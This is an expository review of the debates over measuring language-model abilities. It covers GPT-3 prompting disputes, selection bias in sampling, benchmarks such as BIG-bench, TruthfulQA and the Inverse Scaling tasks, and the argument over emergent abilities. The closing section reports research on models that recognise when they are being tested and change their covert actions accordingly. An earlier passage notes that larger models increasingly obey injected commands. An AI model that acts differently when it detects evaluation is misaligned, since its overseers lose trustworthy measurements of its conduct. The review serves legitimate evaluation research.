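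The second half of the rule is sound, and repeats the lower-bound argument for cloze prompts. If all twenty samples are wrong, the success rate with that prompt and those settings is probably below 14 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), but this result sets no limit on the success rate with other prompts.

The first half depends on how easy the answer is to guess. If a model gives the right answer with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples contain at least one right answer is

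$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A model that answers correctly 5 per cent of the time has a 64 per cent chance of giving at least one correct answer in twenty samples. If the question is what six plus eight makes, a program that picked whole numbers from 1 to 20 at random would have the same chance. On a yes/no question, a coin toss would be right half the time, and almost certainly at least once in twenty tosses. But guessing would almost never produce an obscure surname that does not appear in the prompt, so one correct sample in twenty is good evidence that the model stored the name. For answers that are easier to guess, the evidence is how the success rate compares with the rate that guessing would achieve.

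Searching for a prompt that works causes a similar problem. Random guessing gets eight or more of ten yes/no questions right about 5.5 per cent of the time. If an experimenter tries twenty prompts and the model guesses independently each time, there is a 68 per cent chance that at least one prompt scores eight or more. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and reporting the same prompt's score on another set avoids this problem.

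People also selected among the samples, often without noticing. *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* lists the ways this happens. A user can replace a dull reply with a new sample, or trim a good reply before it goes wrong. The user then posts only the interesting transcripts, and readers share the most interesting of those. Critics selected bad samples in the same way. Contributors suggested that users report how often they redrew a reply, describe the whole range of outputs and include failures. One contributor doubted that this would be enough, because reading that only 30 per cent of the answers were correct does not make the same impression as reading the incorrect 70 per cent. A safer procedure, which the forum experiments rarely followed, is to keep every sample and have someone grade them without knowing which prompt or model each came from.

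### Prompt programming and the translation test

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 compared prompts with no solved examples (zero-shot), one example (one-shot) and typically ten to a hundred (few-shot). More examples usually improved performance, especially in larger models. The paper called this "meta-learning", which suggested that GPT-3 could learn a new task from the prompt, although a footnote left open whether it was doing so or recognising a task it had learned in training.

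Reynolds and McDonell (2021) tested this on translation from French to English. They found that OpenAI's format with ten examples did worse than a prompt with no examples, just the label "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it. When OpenAI's zero-shot prompt failed, the model often had not tried to translate and had instead produced an empty line or another French sentence. Researchers usually report an average BLEU score, which rates each translation from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference translation. An average of 0.2 might mean that every translation was poor, or that half scored 0.4 and the model never attempted the rest.

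The explanation is that "Translate French to English:" followed by a French sentence could be the start of a longer French passage, which the two labels rule out. A single example could even make the translation worse, because the model sometimes treated the example and the next sentence as parts of one story. A follow-up by janus, a pseudonymous writer on GPT-3, suggested that once a prompt made the task clear, further examples added nothing. This is plausible, since a hundred sentence pairs are too few to learn French from. For translation, the examples seem to have worked mainly by specifying the task to a model that could already translate.

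That finding does not extend to every task. janus denied having said that examples are always inferior, and cited an invented language that adds "ro" to the end of English words, which is easier to demonstrate than to describe. A third way to specify a task is to name a character or situation that implies it. For instance, a dialogue between a teacher and a student implies patient explanation and the correction of mistakes without a list of instructions.

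### Failures collected through AI Dungeon

In August 2020 Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, two prominent critics of neural networks, argued in MIT Technology Review that GPT-3 has no idea what it is talking about. They also published every prompt, setting and output, with their grades, in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020). Much of the case against their argument draws on this record.

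OpenAI had refused to give Marcus and Davis access to GPT-3, so they first tried their problems in AI Dungeon. They dropped every problem for which the game gave a reasonable answer and kept no record of how many they dropped. Douglas Summers-Stay, who did have access, then ran the remaining problems on GPT-3 itself, most of them once at temperature 0 and once at 0.7. Marcus and Davis graded 71 of the 157 runs as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed.

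Gwern wrote that GPT-3 had solved half of the problems that AI Dungeon failed (the count is 71 of 157 runs, or 45 per cent, rather than separate problems). He took this as proof that results from the game do not carry over to GPT-3. The blogger nostalgebraist noted that there might have been a hundred unrecorded successes for every recorded failure. Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless" and warned researchers against using the problems as a benchmark. The collection can show that GPT-3 makes certain mistakes, but not how often it makes them.

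The grading was also difficult because a base model continues text, and the prompts had not made clear that a sensible answer was wanted rather than a suitable next line. One prompt describes someone with a bad cold who absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell it and drinks it. At temperature 0, GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." This is absurd as a statement about grape juice, but a reader would half expect it as the next line of a story that has just dwelt on an odd additive and a blocked nose. In another prompt, a restaurant guest without a spoon tries to drink cold soup with his eyeglasses. GPT-3 had him ask a neighbour to share a spoon, which Marcus and Davis marked as a failure because nobody does that in a restaurant. nostalgebraist objected that nobody drinks soup with eyeglasses either. Some answers still count as failures despite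 this objection, such as the advice to dry out rain-soaked flour with a fan and bake with it.

The dispute resumed in 2022. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ran six prompts that GPT-3 had failed on the current version, which answered four correctly, one questionably and one wrongly. Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, then reran the whole set of 80 problems, not counting repetitions. They counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen only from 45 to 50 per cent, although the errors were subtler and the answers stayed closer to the subject. GPT-3 had also got worse on some items. For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, it correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

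Davis and Marcus correctly objected that Alexander's method could detect improvement but not deterioration. If a model answers each problem correctly half the time at random, rerunning the unchanged model on its failures will make half of them seem fixed. But the selection in AI Dungeon had the same flaw in the opposite direction, because it removed successes before the count began.

### The "yo be real" prompt

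Also in 2020, Kevin Lacker reported that GPT-3 answered simple factual questions well but did not object to absurd ones. When asked how many eyes the sun has, it answered that the sun has one. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI replied that Lacker had not told GPT-3 in the prompt that it could object. Cammarata added an introduction in which "a brilliant AI" answers normal questions and says "yo be real" to nonsense, and he included two examples. GPT-3 then began to reject nonsense questions.

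Arram Sabeti tested this more thoroughly in *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*. He gave GPT-3 thirteen worked examples, five of them nonsense, and ran each new question at temperature 0. By his count, it recognised 14 of 15 nonsense questions, missing only one about the volume of a square, and accepted 29 of 36 sensible ones. That is 84 per cent correct overall, compared with 71 per cent for a program that treats every question as sensible.

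Some errors showed that the examples in the prompt were influencing which questions GPT-3 rejected. It rejected "How does a computer hard drive work?" Sabeti noticed that both of his examples beginning with "How" were nonsense. When he added two sensible ones, about changing a tire and about radios, GPT-3 answered the question. (The 29 includes this second attempt, so the score with the original prompt was 28 at best.) GPT-3 also rejected a question about why Hawaii has so many rainbows, apparently because one of the nonsense examples mentioned rainbows and Hawaii. Such errors suggest that GPT-3 was matching words. Other results are harder to explain that way. For example, GPT-3 rejected a question about how many kidneys a pencil has, but said that a cow has two.

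The "yo be real" prompt became famous in June 2022. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had written in The Economist that GPT-3's replies to nonsense questions revealed its hollowness. A LessWrong user called rictic answered that GPT-3 could often tell nonsense questions from sensible ones if the prompt invited it to reply "yo be real" to nonsense. Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, in which case it would also reply "yo be real" to a sensible but odd question.

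Davis also saw a flaw in the existing prompt, because people say things like "yo be real" when a question is unanswerable or pointless, not only when it is meaningless. He therefore allowed three responses: the answer, "I don't know" for meaningful questions that GPT-3 could not answer, and "yo be real" for nonsense. He included three examples and published every question he ran with this prompt.

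The results partly confirmed his suspicion. GPT-3 responded "yo be real" to two odd but meaningful questions, one asking whether there are as many muses as planets and the other about Dutch landscape paintings near a hot dog stand. It also answered "I don't know" to several easy questions, including whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet. Yet it made some of the right distinctions. It responded "I don't know" when asked for the name of the prophet Amos's mother, but "yo be real" when asked for the name of his pet lobster. Where it did give an answer, Davis counted five right and two wrong. He concluded that GPT-3 was probably better than chance at distinguishing the three categories, but that the sample was very small and the model was "certainly not reliable".

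Commenters on rictic's post *contra hofstadter on gpt 3 nonsense* also got mixed results, and each side could find settings that favoured it. In one run, GPT-3 treated a question about Warren Harding's great-grandparents as nonsense. In another, with the same instructions, it supplied names that were apparently wrong. With best-of-20, it replied that there was no record of several obscure facts, which was better than inventing them. But it also answered "yo be real" when asked whether ten elephants fit in a Tesla, a question it had correctly answered "no" under the ordinary setting.

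One comment made a stronger objection to the whole method. A question in ordinary text is very rarely nonsense, so a model that notices nonsense unprompted has to overcome a low prior probability. A prompt that announces nonsense questions does much of that work in advance. In terms of odds,

$$\text{odds after reading}=\text{odds before}\times\text{strength of the evidence}$$

The comment supposed, for illustration, that the prior probability of a question being nonsense is 1 in 10,000 without the announcement and 1 in 3 with it. Without the announcement, the model needs evidence about 40,000 times as likely under nonsense as under sense to assign an 80 per cent probability (odds of 4 to 1) to nonsense. With the announcement, it needs evidence only eight times as likely. An unusual combination of words, like "Obama" and "prime number", might provide a factor of eight even if the model doesn't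 understand the question.

The prompt refuted the claim that GPT-3 had no information that separates sense from nonsense. Hofstadter's examples had not established that claim, because a base model tends to continue the pattern in a plain series of questions and answers, and one silly answer in the transcript makes the next more likely. But the prompt did not show that GPT-3 would identify nonsense without a warning. In December 2022, another commenter reported that ChatGPT, OpenAI's new tuned assistant, handled Hofstadter's questions without the prompt.

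### When some prompts work and others fail

An experiment on sorting shows why the disagreement continued beyond these examples. janus asked GPT-3 to sort lists of five integers. It succeeded 28 per cent of the time with a plain description of the task, 50 per cent with ten examples, and 76 per cent with no examples but a prompt in the style of Python documentation. Five different numbers can be ordered in 120 ways, so random shuffling would succeed less than 1 per cent of the time. GPT-3 clearly had some ability to sort, but it is strange that the best prompt nearly tripled the success rate of the plain description when it contained no extra information about how to sort.

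The fullest discussion of such results is nostalgebraist's *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). Food at the end of a maze gives an animal a reason to show what it can do. GPT-3's training, by contrast, rewarded only accurate guesses about how a text continues. Many of the texts were by people who make mistakes, so much of its task was to reproduce the mistakes a given writer would make. For this reason, nostalgebraist thought that prompting greatly underestimates what a model can do.

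nostalgebraist also thought that prompting exaggerates the gains from larger models. A larger model is better at inferring the task from the prompt, and observers tend to attribute the whole gain to better ability at the task itself. When a person refines the prompt by hand, the experiment measures the person and the model together. He preferred to make the task unambiguous by briefly training the model on it, or by training a small classifier on top of the model. After such training, BERT-Large matched GPT-3's few-shot scores on most tasks in OpenAI's paper, although GPT-3 is about 500 times larger. He wrote that nobody knew whether GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts had shown, or whether most of its size had added little to its abilities. He withdrew the "nobody knows" in an addendum because other researchers had already found a way to tune prompts for GPT-type models, though he knew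 of no such results for a model as large as GPT-3.

Training also has a drawback, since it can add the ability it is meant to reveal. To check for this, researchers who tuned cloze prompts had to run the same tuning on untrained networks. nostalgebraist knew of the objection but doubted that it mattered much, because very small adjustments to a model's parameters gave most of the benefit.

He also made a more radical claim about what it means for a model to have an ability. Suppose two students each get half the answers right on a mathematics test. One has learned half the material. The other can solve every problem but fails at random, or fails when the question says "solve for X" instead of "find X". Language models, nostalgebraist argued, are always the second kind of student, although we normally take a score of 50 per cent as a sign of the first. After reading tens of thousands of samples,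 he no longer saw a stable store of skills, only "stretches of success and failure" at imitating different people.

janus, who later developed the account of GPT-3 as a simulator of many characters, agreed with this description and offered the sorting result in support of it. But janus took the result to mean that GPT-3 had learned the real pattern and could not always reach it. nostalgebraist thought it might have no sorting procedure at all. It might hold compressed memories of many programming tutorials, each with a short list before and after sorting, and an average over these would usually sort a short list of small numbers correctly. In his view, the unreliability was the sign that this was happening. English grammar, which GPT-3 gets right in almost any context, was his example of something it had really learned.

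If the model relies on remembered examples, it should fail on longer lists or unfamiliar kinds of item, whereas a general procedure should still work on them. This test is imperfect because a network with a fixed number of layers may run out of steps on a long list even if its method is general. One participant in *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3?* had raised the same question about addition. Success on sums of up to three digits might come from a stored table, and the experimenters had not looked closely at what the wrong answers to longer sums had in common.

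The two also disagreed about how much scale would help. janus pointed out that small gains in reliability compound over many steps. If a task takes 100 tokens and any error is fatal, a model that gets each token right 90 per cent of the time almost never succeeds ($0.9^{100}$ is about 0.00003). Its success rate rises to 37 per cent if it gets each token right 99 per cent of the time, and to 90 per cent with 99.9 per cent accuracy per token. An unreliable ability could therefore become dependable quite suddenly. nostalgebraist accepted the arithmetic but replied that writing ordinary prose also takes many steps, and its quality had improved smoothly.

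Part of the argument was about what "ability" meant. Gwern looked at the best prompt, which is the right way to learn whether someone could get GPT-3 to sort a list. Learning whether GPT-3 would sort a list whenever sorting was called for requires looking at the whole range of reasonable prompts, so the 28 per cent result is as important as the 76 per cent one.

### Loom and mode collapse

AI Dungeon did not save the replies that a user had rejected, so readers of a transcript saw only the ones the user had kept. In 2021 janus built Loom, an interface that saves every reply. The user submits a text and requests several continuations, each of which becomes a branch. The user can then extend a branch, edit it, or return to an earlier point and take another. Anyone reading the resulting tree can inspect the alternatives at each fork.

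Loom made selection visible but also much more powerful. If a writer picks one of five continuations at each of twenty forks, the final text is one path out of $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion. In *language ex machina*, which is made of model output, janus said that the text was "curated" and that passages without some kind of sense were not selected for continuation. The purpose was to steer the model towards ideas that janus already had in mind. Such a text shows what a model and a determined reader can produce together, but it is poor evidence of what the model tends to write.

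A tree of continuations is useful only if the branches differ, and with OpenAI's tuned models they often did not. Davis and Marcus noticed this in June 2022 with text-davinci-002, the version they used for their second test. They and Alexander had separately run the same problem, about a lawyer in a bathing suit, at temperature 0.7. The first fifteen words of the two replies were the same, except that one had "court attire" and the other "attire for court". Two samples are weak evidence, but Davis and Marcus also found the model generally less variable than its 2020 predecessor.

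In November 2022 janus described the effect at length and called it mode collapse, a term from research on image generators, where it means producing only a few kinds of picture. When asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 nearly always began by saying that the question has no single answer, whereas the base model gave many different replies. Raising the temperature did little to vary the output. If one token has a probability of 99.9 per cent at temperature 1 and the only alternative has 0.1 per cent, the first is still about 32 times as likely as the second at temperature 2.

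janus at first blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model to produce text that scores well with a second model, itself trained on people's ratings. That turned out to be wrong for text-davinci-002, and janus corrected the post and changed its title. OpenAI's documentation stated that the company had trained this model by ordinary imitation, on answers written by people and on model outputs to which human raters had given the top score. The observations stood, but they could no longer be evidence about reinforcement learning. Imitating a narrow selection of approved answers was apparently enough to narrow the output.

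Researchers who relied on repeated sampling therefore could not treat tuned models as equivalent to base models. A correct answer that a base model produced once in twenty samples might almost never appear in the tuned model's output, even if the information was still stored in its parameters.

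## Crowd-sourced benchmarks as tests of hidden abilities

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed rule for scoring the answers. This keeps people from quietly dropping questions a model gets right or resampling a bad reply, as they often did when they prompted GPT-3 by hand. Between 2021 and 2023, several groups built benchmarks to find out which abilities language models had picked up without being taught them, and whether larger models had more of these abilities.

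An exploratory benchmark begins with a suspicion, for example that models overlook the word "not". Someone writes a few hundred items that a model can answer correctly only if it handles negation, decides how to score them, and tests several models from one family, which differ mainly in size. A score that rises with size suggests that larger models have more of the ability, but the items or the scoring method can also produce the rise by themselves.

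### BIG-bench and the career of one task

The largest of these projects was BIG-bench (Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark, 2022). People from OpenAI, Google and the wider AI and software communities contributed more than 200 tasks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), human experts attempted every task to check the items and provide a human score for comparison.

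In one task, "geometric shapes", the model must identify a figure from its drawing commands in SVG, an image format used on web pages. A language model trained on a lot of web code might have learned some geometry from it without seeing a picture.

Suzgun and colleagues included the geometric shapes task in BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), their 2022 selection of 23 tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), a task needed at least 103 examples, no more than three subtasks, a human baseline, and scoring by multiple choice or exact match. It also qualified only if no reported model had beaten the average human rater on it. The BBH version has 250 questions with 11 options each, so guessing scores about 9 per cent.

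By early 2025 leading models scored over 90 per cent on BBH, and developers had stopped reporting it. Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, also found a flaw in the geometric shapes task. Whenever the commands included exactly three of the type "L", which draws a straight line, the answer was "triangle". A program that counts one letter can answer those items, so a good score on them is not evidence that a model understands geometry. Guessing was also fairly effective on BBH, since eight of the 23 tasks have two options and another five have at most five.

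Kazemi and colleagues replaced every task with a harder one. In the new version of the geometric shapes task, the commands can draw several figures, and the model must select every listed figure that appears. At launch, the best general-purpose model scored 9.8 per cent on the new benchmark and the best reasoning model scored 44.8 per cent. These are harmonic means, which a single low score pulls down sharply (scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary mean of 50 and a harmonic mean of 18). The designers had also revised each task until two Google models both scored below 70 per cent on it, so some of the difficulty is specific to those two models. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) still calls the scores of the strongest reasoning models "modest" but gives no figure, and the remark may only repeat the launch results.

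### TruthfulQA

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) started from the suspicion that a model trained to predict human text would learn popular errors along with facts, and that a larger model would learn the errors better. They called the resulting mistakes imitative falsehoods. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you smash a mirror, which is true but uninformative, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

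TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. Three researchers wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, tried them on the largest GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used what they had learned to write another 380 without trying them on the model. They graded the answers by hand. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" always passed, and they therefore also recorded whether each answer was informative.

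| Per cent of answers | Best model (largest GPT-3, "helpful" prompt) | Human participant |
|---|---|---|
| True | 58 | 94 |
| True and informative | 21 | 87 |
| False and informative | 42 | 6 |

More than half of GPT-3's true answers were uninformative. Changing the prompt considerably affected how many answers were true, but hardly affected how many were both true and informative. The "helpful" prompt seems mostly to have made GPT-3's answers more evasive.

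Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in EleutherAI's GPT-Neo/J family was 17 per cent less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. Part of this pattern could come from how Lin and colleagues chose the questions, since discarding those the largest GPT-3 answered correctly lowers its score relative to smaller GPT-3 models. Marcus and Davis similarly put GPT-3 at a disadvantage when they dropped every problem that AI Dungeon solved. But GPT-Neo/J and GPT-2 showed the same trend, even though nobody had filtered the questions against them. Lin and colleagues also wrote questions with the same syntax that did not involve misconceptions, and the larger models did better on these. Awkward wording is therefore unlikely to explain the trend, and imitation remains the best explanation.

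The trend did not hold for every model family. On a multiple-choice version, DeepMind's Gopher models scored near chance at every size except the largest, 280 billion parameters, which scored more than 20 percentage points above chance.

The answer key is also imperfect. A checker who saw one true and one false reference answer for each of 100 questions disagreed with the key on 7 of them, and the researchers marked 6 per cent of the human participant's answers as false. They suspected that some of these disagreements were the checker's and participant's own mistakes. This much disagreement hardly mattered when the best model scored 58 per cent, but it makes differences between models scoring above about 93 per cent hard to interpret.

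### The Inverse Scaling Prize

TruthfulQA was an early case of inverse scaling, where performance gets worse as models get larger. In 2022 a public contest offered prizes of up to $100,000 for more cases. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that the contest received 99 submissions over two rounds. The organizers awarded eleven third prizes of $5,000 each and no higher prizes, because no task showed convincingly enough that the failure would matter in practice.

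Entries used a format similar to BIG-bench's, and the route from idea to result is well documented. Zhengping Zhou and Yuhui Zhang suspected that models overlook negation. They took an existing multiple-choice test, kept the questions that contain "is", and had a program insert "not" after it. One item then asked what a beagle is not a type of, with "dog" and "pigeon" as the options. The task, NeQA, has 300 such items. To score an item, the contest's program took the model's probabilities for "A" and "B" and rescaled them so that they added up to 1:

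$$P_{\text{right}}=\frac{P(\text{B})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})}$$

The loss on each item is $-\log P_{\text{right}}$, where $P_{\text{right}}$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Contestants had to submit GPT-3 results with their entries, and the organisers then ran the tasks on unreleased models from Anthropic and DeepMind to rule out any that exploited some quirk of GPT-3. They also had people answer a sample of the items to check that they agreed with the answer key, because a quiz with its true and false labels swapped would show perfect inverse scaling. On NeQA, people agreed with the key 98 per cent of the time.

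Small models scored about 50 per cent on NeQA, which is chance. In several families, models trained with more than about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations scored lower. A score well below chance is more informative than one at chance, because a model must be responding to something in the question to be reliably wrong. The larger models had apparently connected beagles with dogs and ignored the "not".

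McKenzie and colleagues proposed four causes for the eleven results. In some tasks, the model follows a memorised text or meaning instead of the instructions. In one, it imitates a common human logical error. Tasks in a third group, which includes NeQA, each contain an easier "distractor" task that the model performs instead of the real one. In the rest, the worked examples in the prompt are correct but suggest the wrong rule.

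Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, then ran all eleven tasks on Google's PaLM. Its largest version had 540 billion parameters and used about five times as much training computation as any model in the contest. The trend reversed on six tasks, and on a seventh PaLM improved with size. Results for GPT-4 exist for six tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | PaLM, as size increases | GPT-4 |
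|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its errors | Worse, then better | |
| Memo Trap | Give a famous quotation a new ending | Worse, then better | Below chance |
| Modus Tollens | Recognise a valid argument from "not Q" to "not P" | Worse, then better | Near perfect |
| NeQA | Answer a question with "not" in it | Worse, then better | |
| Sig Figs | Round to significant figures | Worse, then better | |
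| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and ignore its outcome | Worse, then better | 100 per cent |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after misleading examples | Better | Near perfect |
| Redefine | Use a familiar symbol in a new sense | Worse | |
| Prompt Injection | Copy out a command without obeying it | Worse | |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern | Worse | Mixed |
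| Into the Unknown | Choose the fact that adds information | Worse | Good |

Wei, Kim and colleagues speculate that a distractor task explains the reversals. Small models would be unable to do either the distractor or the real task, so they would guess. Medium-sized models could do only the distractor, so they would answer wrongly, while the largest could do the real task. The researchers did not test this by measuring performance on the distractors separately. Some tasks also remained unsolved despite the reversal. On NeQA, even the best PaLM model was close to chance, and on Resisting Correction, the largest did worse than the smallest.

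Adding one worked example to the prompt turned the four remaining downward trends flat or U-shaped, so some of the failures came from misunderstanding the task. On Prompt Injection, by contrast, models in several families improved up to about $10^{21}$ training operations, then got worse as they became better at obeying the injected command. Extrapolating from the smaller models would therefore have underestimated the larger ones in some cases and overestimated them in others.

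### Why a score does not identify a concept

The correct answer to all 1,236 items in the Modus Tollens task is "Yes", so a perfect score can be misleading. Most models scored close to 100 or 0 per cent, and the small ones scored highest. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a slight bias towards "Yes" or "No" would produce this pattern. The small models' high scores are therefore no evidence that they could follow the argument, and the larger models' low scores are only weak evidence that they had learned a human fallacy. Including invalid arguments, for which the answer is "No", would have distinguished logical ability from bias.

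A model can also solve an item in an unexpected but legitimate way. When Kazemi and colleagues tried to make a BBH task about true and false expressions harder by lengthening the expressions, accuracy stayed high because the model had written each expression as a line of Python and evaluated that. Whether this counts as the ability the task was meant to measure depends on what the testers wanted to know. The same difficulty affects tests of moral judgement and of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe. A different prompt format can also change the score.

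A separate problem is that the test may be in the training data. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) notes that developers train models on huge amounts of web text, that most benchmarks are on the web, and that outsiders can no longer inspect the training data. They therefore cannot tell whether a model has learned a rule or remembers the answer. Suppose that a model has memorised the answers to a share $c$ of the items and would get a share $a$ of the others right. Its score is

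$$c+(1-c)\,a$$

With half the items memorised and a true success rate of 40 per cent, the model scores 70 per cent.

Contamination can also create a false trend with model size. McKenzie and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that a tenfold increase in size leads a model to memorise roughly 19 per cent more of its training data, so scores on a leaked test could rise with size even if the models all had the same underlying ability. TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so a newer model may do well because it was trained on them. The best check is to write new questions by the same method and see whether the score holds. Tasks like Memo Trap and Redefine instead change a familiar text so that remembering the original leads to the wrong answer.

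### How a smooth gain can look sudden

Even with well-made test items, the choice of scoring method can change the apparent result. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with probability $p$. Under exact match, which gives credit only for a flawless answer, the model's expected score is $p^{10}$. The figures below are for seven imaginary models of increasing size.

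| Accuracy per token (per cent) | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Exact match (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 4 | 0.6 |
| 70 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 80 | 2 | 10.7 |
| 90 | 1 | 34.9 |
| 95 | 0.5 | 59.9 |
| 99 | 0.1 | 90.4 |

The middle column falls steadily. The last column barely moves for the first three models and then rises sharply, although nothing special happened between 70 and 80 per cent. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. With 100 questions, the first model has a 91 per cent chance of getting none right, in which case the experimenter would report that it lacks the ability. With 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right. The same compounding led janus to expect an unreliable ability to become dependable quite quickly.

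### The dispute over emergent abilities

Sudden jumps in performance as models grew were among the most discussed findings about language models in 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Several of the paper's clearest examples came from BIG-bench. On a task combining three-digit addition and subtraction with two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, where the score rose sharply. Scores for Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion. The pattern was similar for unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and transliterating from the phonetic alphabet.

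"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" already contained the main objection, that exact-match scoring can hide gradual improvement. It reports that on six emergent BIG-bench tasks, the log-probability of the right answer was already improving in models whose scores were still flat. But Wei, Tay and colleagues thought this explained only part of the effect, since jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, where models don't have to produce a long answer exactly.

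Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), made the objection into a general explanation. They assumed that the loss per token falls smoothly with the number of parameters $N$, as a power law with constants $c>0$ and $\alpha<0$. The probability of getting $L$ tokens right is then approximately

$$\text{Accuracy}(N)\approx\Big(e^{-(N/c)^{\alpha}}\Big)^{L}$$

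which is the calculation in the table above with $p$ tied to the model's size. They concede that tokens are not really independent.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" (2023) tested whether sudden jumps in ability depend on how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Under exact match, accuracy jumped as the models got larger. When the same outputs were rescored by edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or changed to correct the answer, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models were right more often than chance. This is strong evidence about arithmetic in GPT-3, because only the scoring and the number of questions changed.

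Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence about BIG-bench is less direct. More than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities claimed there had appeared under exact match or under multiple-choice grading, which gives a point only if the right option has the highest probability. This would be less striking if most BIG-bench tasks used those two scores anyway. For several tasks on which LaMDA had jumped, the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grading with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the right answer. About 220 tasks, 40 scores and 10 model families also give some 88,000 combinations, so a few jumps should appear by chance. Despite their paper's title, they claim only that some reported abilities are mirages and allow that others may be real.

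Jason Wei, lead author on the 2022 paper, replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that users who ask for the sum of 15 and 23 want 38, and that partial credit for 37 doesn't help them. A smooth score would be valuable if it predicted when exact match will rise sharply, but he had seen no substantial evidence that any score did so. He also showed that the loss curve itself bends abruptly on the phonetic transliteration task. He doubted that a different score would straighten the curves for the inverse-scaling tasks on which models get worse before they suddenly improve.

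A more technical reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), argues that the smooth scores can mislead too. The Brier score for a question with four options adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. If the right answers are evenly spread across the options, a model that always puts 100 per cent on "A" averages 1.5, and one that always puts 25 per cent on each option averages 0.75. The second looks twice as good, although neither uses the question. A model's score could therefore improve smoothly for some time just because the model becomes less overconfident, before the ability itself appears abruptly. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, agrees, and lists modular arithmetic and the periodic table among the tasks on which performance still jumps.

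By 2026 the evidence partly supported each side. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases, but that researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous scores, in the loss on single examples and in models' internal representations during training. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) adds that when a jump occurs depends on chance. Among models of the same size that differ only in their random starting values, only some acquire a given ability. The researchers could also make an ability appear earlier by altering a few attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens.

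A model that scores zero may already have nearly everything the task requires, so a flat curve of scores across smaller models is poor evidence that they have learned nothing relevant. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it holds up when the score and the prompt are changed, when easy and hard items are analyzed separately, and when the mechanism is examined. Most of the claims from 2022 had not been tested in all these ways.

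### Models that recognise a test

The designers of BIG-bench and TruthfulQA could assume that a model would treat a test question like any other text. Newer models can often tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) summarises an earlier study in which nine leading models sorted 1,000 transcripts into these two groups. The best result was an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that the model would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 83 per cent of the time (guessing gives 50). For transcripts in which an AI system carries out a task with tools, the best result was 0.95.

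A model's ability to recognise that it is being tested is easy to underestimate, because the model may not mention it. The UK's AI Security Institute compared two of Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, Opus 4.6. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the rate of unprompted remarks by the model that it was being tested fell from 11.0 per cent for Opus 4.5 to 2.3 per cent for Opus 4.6, but the rate at which it identified the test when asked afterwards rose from 12.5 to 45.5 per cent. Someone who only searched the transcripts for unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

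There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Schoen and colleagues (2025) inserted or removed reasoning about being tested in models' written chains of thought, the rate of covert actions changed. This is a bigger problem for tests of conduct than for tests of skill, because a model could act honestly only when it recognises a test of honesty, but it would still have to do the sum in an arithmetic test it recognised.

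*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes on the hidden states of six models to separate test prompts from real ones. In every model, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7. The distinction is therefore decodable, but a probe could reach such a score from style alone, because test questions tend to be tidier and more self-contained than real requests.

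## Psychological tests and questions about values

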